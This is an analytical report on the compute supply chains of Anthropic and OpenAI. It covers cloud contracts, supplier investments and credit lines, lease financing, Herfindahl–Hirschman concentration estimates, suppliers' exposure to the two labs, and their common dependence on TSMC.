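Anthropic also depends on the big cloud companies more than they depend on it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares each contract's yearly value with the supplier's total revenue. The contracts equal 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, about 2% for Microsoft and about 4% for Google's parent, Alphabet. The figure is 63% for SpaceX, and Nscale's contract is worth about 23 times its revenue. The comparison understates Anthropic's importance to the suppliers' cloud businesses, since Anthropic accounts for $110 billion, or about 19%, of the orders that Amazon's cloud has yet to fulfill. Still, Amazon could survive the loss of Anthropic much more easily than Nscale could.

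### Suppliers that invest and lend

Google and Amazon had funded Anthropic since 2023, and in 2026 both added credit to their investments. In March Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. But Anthropic has to meet revenue targets and conditions in certain contracts with other computing suppliers. If it misses the revenue targets, Google can delay the money, so the credit is poor protection against weak sales. Anthropic says it has usually beaten such targets, and it had drawn none of the credit by the end of June.

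Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April and offered up to $15 billion of credit, in steps of $5 billion. Each step depends on computing capacity under the two companies' contracts reaching a milestone. Amazon's credit therefore grows with the capacity Anthropic has to pay Amazon for. This resembles the "circular spending" that FTC staff described in the earlier deals.

The contracts cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%. Google held 13.4% after the public offering, and Amazon held 14.6% of the shares then outstanding. Amazon's stake seems to exceed its cap, most likely because the cap uses a broader count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Without the cap, Amazon would have held 23.6%, because it also owns interest-free notes from its earlier investments that convert into shares as the cap allows. If the notes don't convert, Anthropic has to repay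 them when they mature, and Amazon can choose to deduct the repayment from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts.

The caps do little to protect Anthropic because each investor can waive its own cap. A stronger protection is that the investors' shares normally carry no vote. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of shareholder votes through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

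More suppliers became shareholders in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares at the public price of $83. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each. A subsidiary of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, paid the remaining $500 million. Google's purchase reduces its credit line by up to $10 billion, so only part of the purchase was additional support.

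The public offering itself brought Anthropic about $91.6 billion, three and a half times as much as the seven suppliers paid. That should make the company less dependent on suppliers for capital, at least for a few years, but it doesn't reduce the minimum payments.

### What Anthropic Direct changes

Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business and computing plans that would help them compete. If machines arrived late during a shortage, a contract might let Anthropic claim compensation or cancel, but not get replacements immediately.

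Anthropic hopes to replace its expensive short-term computing through a program called Anthropic Direct. Despite the name, Anthropic leases the computing equipment, and other companies find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers. Anthropic reserves the buildings early but waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain." It expects Direct to account for a growing share of its investment in computing.

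Anthropic no longer needs to rent from a hyperscaler for the work it moves to Direct. Amazon and Google can't divert those machines to their own models or observe from inside their data centers how Anthropic uses them. Choosing the chips later also gives Anthropic more room to make chipmakers compete for its business. But Direct doesn't shorten the existing cloud contracts. If Anthropic's growth slowed, it could be paying for both leased machines and unused cloud capacity.

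Direct also creates a large new tie to Broadcom, which is now Anthropic's equipment lessor, lender and shareholder. Broadcom is leasing equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent with notes, or promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract, under which the notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent put off for three years would grow to about $1.3 billion. Anthropic can't take any of the $42 billion in cash or spend it with another supplier.

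Google remains involved, because at least some of the leased chips are its TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would use the money to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centers reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom would cover some of the lenders' losses if the chips lost too much value. Anthropic would run these chips outside Google's data centers but still depend on Google's chip designs.

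Anthropic would also depend on lenders it has no contract with. It acknowledged in its November 2 amendment that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that without it they might deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing. Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money, and Anthropic's commitment to Lambda falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site. Amazon and Google can pay for construction from their much larger businesses. By using smaller suppliers, Anthropic avoids some of the risk that a competitor will put its own needs first, but takes on the risk that a partner will run out of money.

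Direct does not replace the clouds as sales channels either. Their marketplaces brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic pays each cloud a fee for those sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share at 48% for the first half, which implies that it fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic also has its own contracts with these customers, so it could keep some of them if it fell out with a cloud provider. But customers who buy Claude with money they have already committed to spend with a cloud provider, as OpenAI's customers can also do for its models, would have less reason to follow Anthropic elsewhere.

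## Whether concentration has fallen or only been rearranged

OpenAI and Anthropic both have more suppliers than in 2024, but that alone does not make the market for AI computing less concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. If one supplier has the whole market, the index is 100², or 10,000.

Suppose two labs of equal size each rent all their computing from a different cloud. The HHI of each lab's purchases is 10,000, and the HHI of the market is 50² + 50², or 5,000, because each cloud makes half the sales. If each lab then splits its purchases evenly between the two clouds, the HHI of its purchases falls to 5,000, but the market's HHI stays at 5,000 because each cloud still makes half the sales.

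### The index applied to the contracts

Google is due 44% of the minimum payments in Anthropic's November 2 filing, Amazon 40% and Microsoft 16%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 3,780, or about 3,740 with the higher Microsoft figure in the final prospectus. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equally large suppliers, here 2.7. In the earlier deals that FTC staff examined, Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google, for an HHI of about 5,100, or two equal suppliers. Anthropic's three cloud contracts are therefore only a little less concentrated than its earlier two.

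Adding the full $120.5 billion SpaceX deal would lower the index to about 2,740, but Anthropic can end most of that deal early. At the deal's full rate, SpaceX would receive over half of yearly payments, and an index based on those payments would be about 3,540.

OpenAI started near 10,000, with almost everything on Azure. Its current contracts are harder to add up because it has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) draws on suppliers' filings and company announcements to reach a total of $730.4 billion:

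| Supplier | Value | What supports the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Oracle's June 2025 filing shows an unnamed contract worth over $30 billion a year. The total comes from press reports and OpenAI. |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | OpenAI published this figure with its new contract terms in October 2025. |
| Amazon | $138 billion | This is the ledger's $248 billion for Amazon minus Anthropic's $110 billion. The November 2025 contract accounts for $38 billion of it. |
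| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | CoreWeave's contracts total $22.4 billion, which leaves $20 billion for Cerebras, a chipmaker that also rents out computing. |

These values give an HHI of about 3,230, equivalent to roughly three equal suppliers. The Oracle figure is the least certain. If Oracle received only the $30 billion a year in its filing, it would get $150 billion over five years and Microsoft would be OpenAI's largest supplier, but the HHI would fall only slightly, to about 3,120.

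The two labs' combined purchases have also become less concentrated, unlike those in the example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses press reports that put 2024 cloud spending at $6.8 billion for OpenAI and $2.5 billion for Anthropic. The combined HHI that year was about 5,700 if Anthropic divided its spending in line with its promises. It falls to about 2,500 for OpenAI's contracts and Anthropic's three cloud minimums in late 2026. Most of the fall comes from Oracle, which won the largest contract. But Oracle is itself a hyperscaler, and together with Microsoft and Amazon it holds 94% of the value of OpenAI's contracts.

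Contract values are also a poor guide to how much computing the labs have today. AIStockWire counts them at face value, even when they are only upper limits. The contracts cover different periods, and a dollar buys less computing in a short-term rental than under a long contract. Sean notes that the clouds receive the money only as they deliver capacity, and that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

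### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

To get these shares, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have supplied. It then assigns the chips to owners, using company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports, and converts them into H100-equivalents. This method has several weaknesses:

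- Epoch AI is especially unsure how many Nvidia chips most hyperscalers bought before 2024 and Oracle before 2025, so the 63% is less certain than the 71%.
- It counts most chips when the chipmaker records the sale, which can be months before they start running.
- It leaves out chips smuggled into China.
- H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed, but real performance depends on the work.

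The estimate also doesn't measure the rental market, because Meta had no cloud business and Google uses many of its chips for search, advertising and its own models. But Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to customers. The estimate counts those chips as the neoclouds', so the hyperscalers control more computing than they own.

Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, so the series ends before most of the capacity under the new contracts came into service. Newer data would show whether Oracle's purchases for OpenAI raised the hyperscalers' share further. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX wouldn't affect that share, because SpaceX still owns the chips it rents out.

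Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five largest AI developers used at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
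| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI estimate is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales figures. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same answer. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, and Anthropic's reported spending, at 42% of OpenAI's, suggests a wider gap.

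OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share is growing because OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If the two labs started at 20% and both rates continued, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that computing can keep growing so fast without an economic transformation.

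### The case for each view

The main argument that dependence has loosened is that suppliers have made concessions to win the labs' business, which a company with a captive customer rarely needs to do. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and then its exclusive licence. AMD offered its shares to OpenAI for a cent each, and Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion.

New entrants have helped too. In 2023 OpenAI had nowhere to send the users Azure couldn't serve, but in 2026 Anthropic could rent more than 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX when it needed capacity quickly. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it spreads its computing across so many providers.

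Portable models give the labs more bargaining power. Claude runs on chips from four makers, and customers can buy both labs' models through all three major clouds. Quartz argues that the chips designed by Google, Amazon and Microsoft could become credible bargaining tools against Nvidia, even if they can't fully replace its products.

The opposing case is that the labs have more suppliers, but the same few companies still hold most of the power, often in several roles at once. Zinner points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. All three also develop competing models. Rolfes also supports this side, saying that the hyperscalers are "essentially financing their customer" and asking how long Anthropic can use them as a bank.

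The labs' backers also overlap more than they did in 2024. By late 2026 Microsoft and Amazon had each invested in both labs and rented computing to both. This resembles the two-cloud example because each lab gained a second backer from the same small group.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion. These figures leave out the data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves, so 89% is not the two labs' share of all demand. But their orders can make computing more expensive for everyone else. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers the two labs the most likely cause.

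### Whether a lab could leave a supplier

Neither lab could easily leave its largest suppliers. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can end the three cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them. Anthropic can also cancel parts of another $218 billion in contracts. OpenAI can cancel parts of its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, but public documents don't show whether it can cancel the $688 billion it has promised to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

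A fast-growing lab can have bargaining power even if it can't leave its current supplier. If its computing capacity quadruples in a year, three-quarters of its capacity at year's end is new, and suppliers may compete to provide it. OpenAI used this advantage in 2025, when it gave most of its new business to companies other than Microsoft.

However, the labs have now signed contracts for much of the capacity they will need to grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. It can still bargain over any capacity it needs beyond those commitments. But if demand slowed, it would have little new business to offer a competing supplier and would still owe the minimum payments in its existing contracts.

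Having several suppliers protects a lab against a failure at one of them. If Oracle opens a site late, OpenAI can run at least some of the work elsewhere, provided another supplier has spare machines. Rolfes warns that this protection is limited because contracted capacity can't be used until it has power, permits and working equipment.

### What the suppliers stand to lose

The suppliers also depend on the labs, some of them heavily. One measure is OpenAI's share of a supplier's order backlog, the revenue that customers have promised but the supplier hasn't yet earned. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results give its commercial backlog, and Finviz and Fortune (2025) give those of Oracle and CoreWeave:

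| Supplier | Order backlog | OpenAI's commitment | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $523 billion (late 2025) | $300 billion | 57% |
| CoreWeave | $56 billion (September 2025) | $22.4 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | $250 billion | 37% |
| Amazon's cloud | $578 billion (September 2026) | $138 billion | 24% |

These shares are rough because they use the full value of each contract, although OpenAI has already received and paid for some of the computing. Microsoft's share may also leave out what OpenAI still owes under older agreements. The backlog figures for Oracle and CoreWeave are about a year old, and CoreWeave has since added Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up another 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, bringing the two labs' combined share to about 43%.

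Microsoft earns most of its revenue from customers other than OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue, including revenue-share payments as well as cloud fees. At the end of the quarter OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills, up from $6 billion in June, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026). Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of the AI business's revenue to OpenAI.

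Oracle is much more exposed. eWeek's *Oracle Lease Commitments Surge Nearly 150% Amid AI Infrastructure Expansion* reports that Oracle had committed to $248 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, lasting 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract lasts five years, so if OpenAI didn't renew, Oracle would have to find other tenants for a decade or more. Oracle had also promised $95.2 billion to its own suppliers, which it would owe even if customers took up the capacity late.

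This gives OpenAI some protection, since cutting it off would hurt Oracle badly. It also means that bad news about OpenAI can make its suppliers' borrowing more expensive. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that had circulated earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, who caution that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the declines. The Information reports that investors have also demanded higher interest from companies that rely on OpenAI's future payments. OpenAI has built much of its capacity with money these companies borrowed, so it could pay more too.

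Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, expects little near-term contract risk for the large clouds, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies focused on renting out computing could be more exposed if the computing shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand. The shortage therefore hurts the labs but also keeps some of their newer suppliers in business. If the weaker suppliers failed, the labs would have fewer alternatives to the hyperscalers.

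Having several suppliers protects a lab less when the same event could hurt them all. If Oracle, CoreWeave and the developers of their data centers all depend on OpenAI's payments and on nervous lenders, they could run into trouble together.

### The same chip factories

Buying from more clouds does little to diversify the factories that make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic can move work among all four, but its HHI by processor manufacturer would be close to 10,000. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

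The labs depended on TSMC before they signed the new contracts, and they still do. Nvidia already used TSMC when OpenAI rented everything from Microsoft.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made more progress in choosing among chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power. OpenAI still used mostly Nvidia chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by then, about two-thirds of the world total of roughly 20 million. But whichever chips the labs choose, the designers must compete for TSMC's production capacity.

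TSMC doesn't run a cloud or sell an AI model, so it has less reason than Google or Amazon to put its own products ahead of a lab's. But a long shutdown of its Taiwanese factories would cut the supply of new chips to every major cloud at once.
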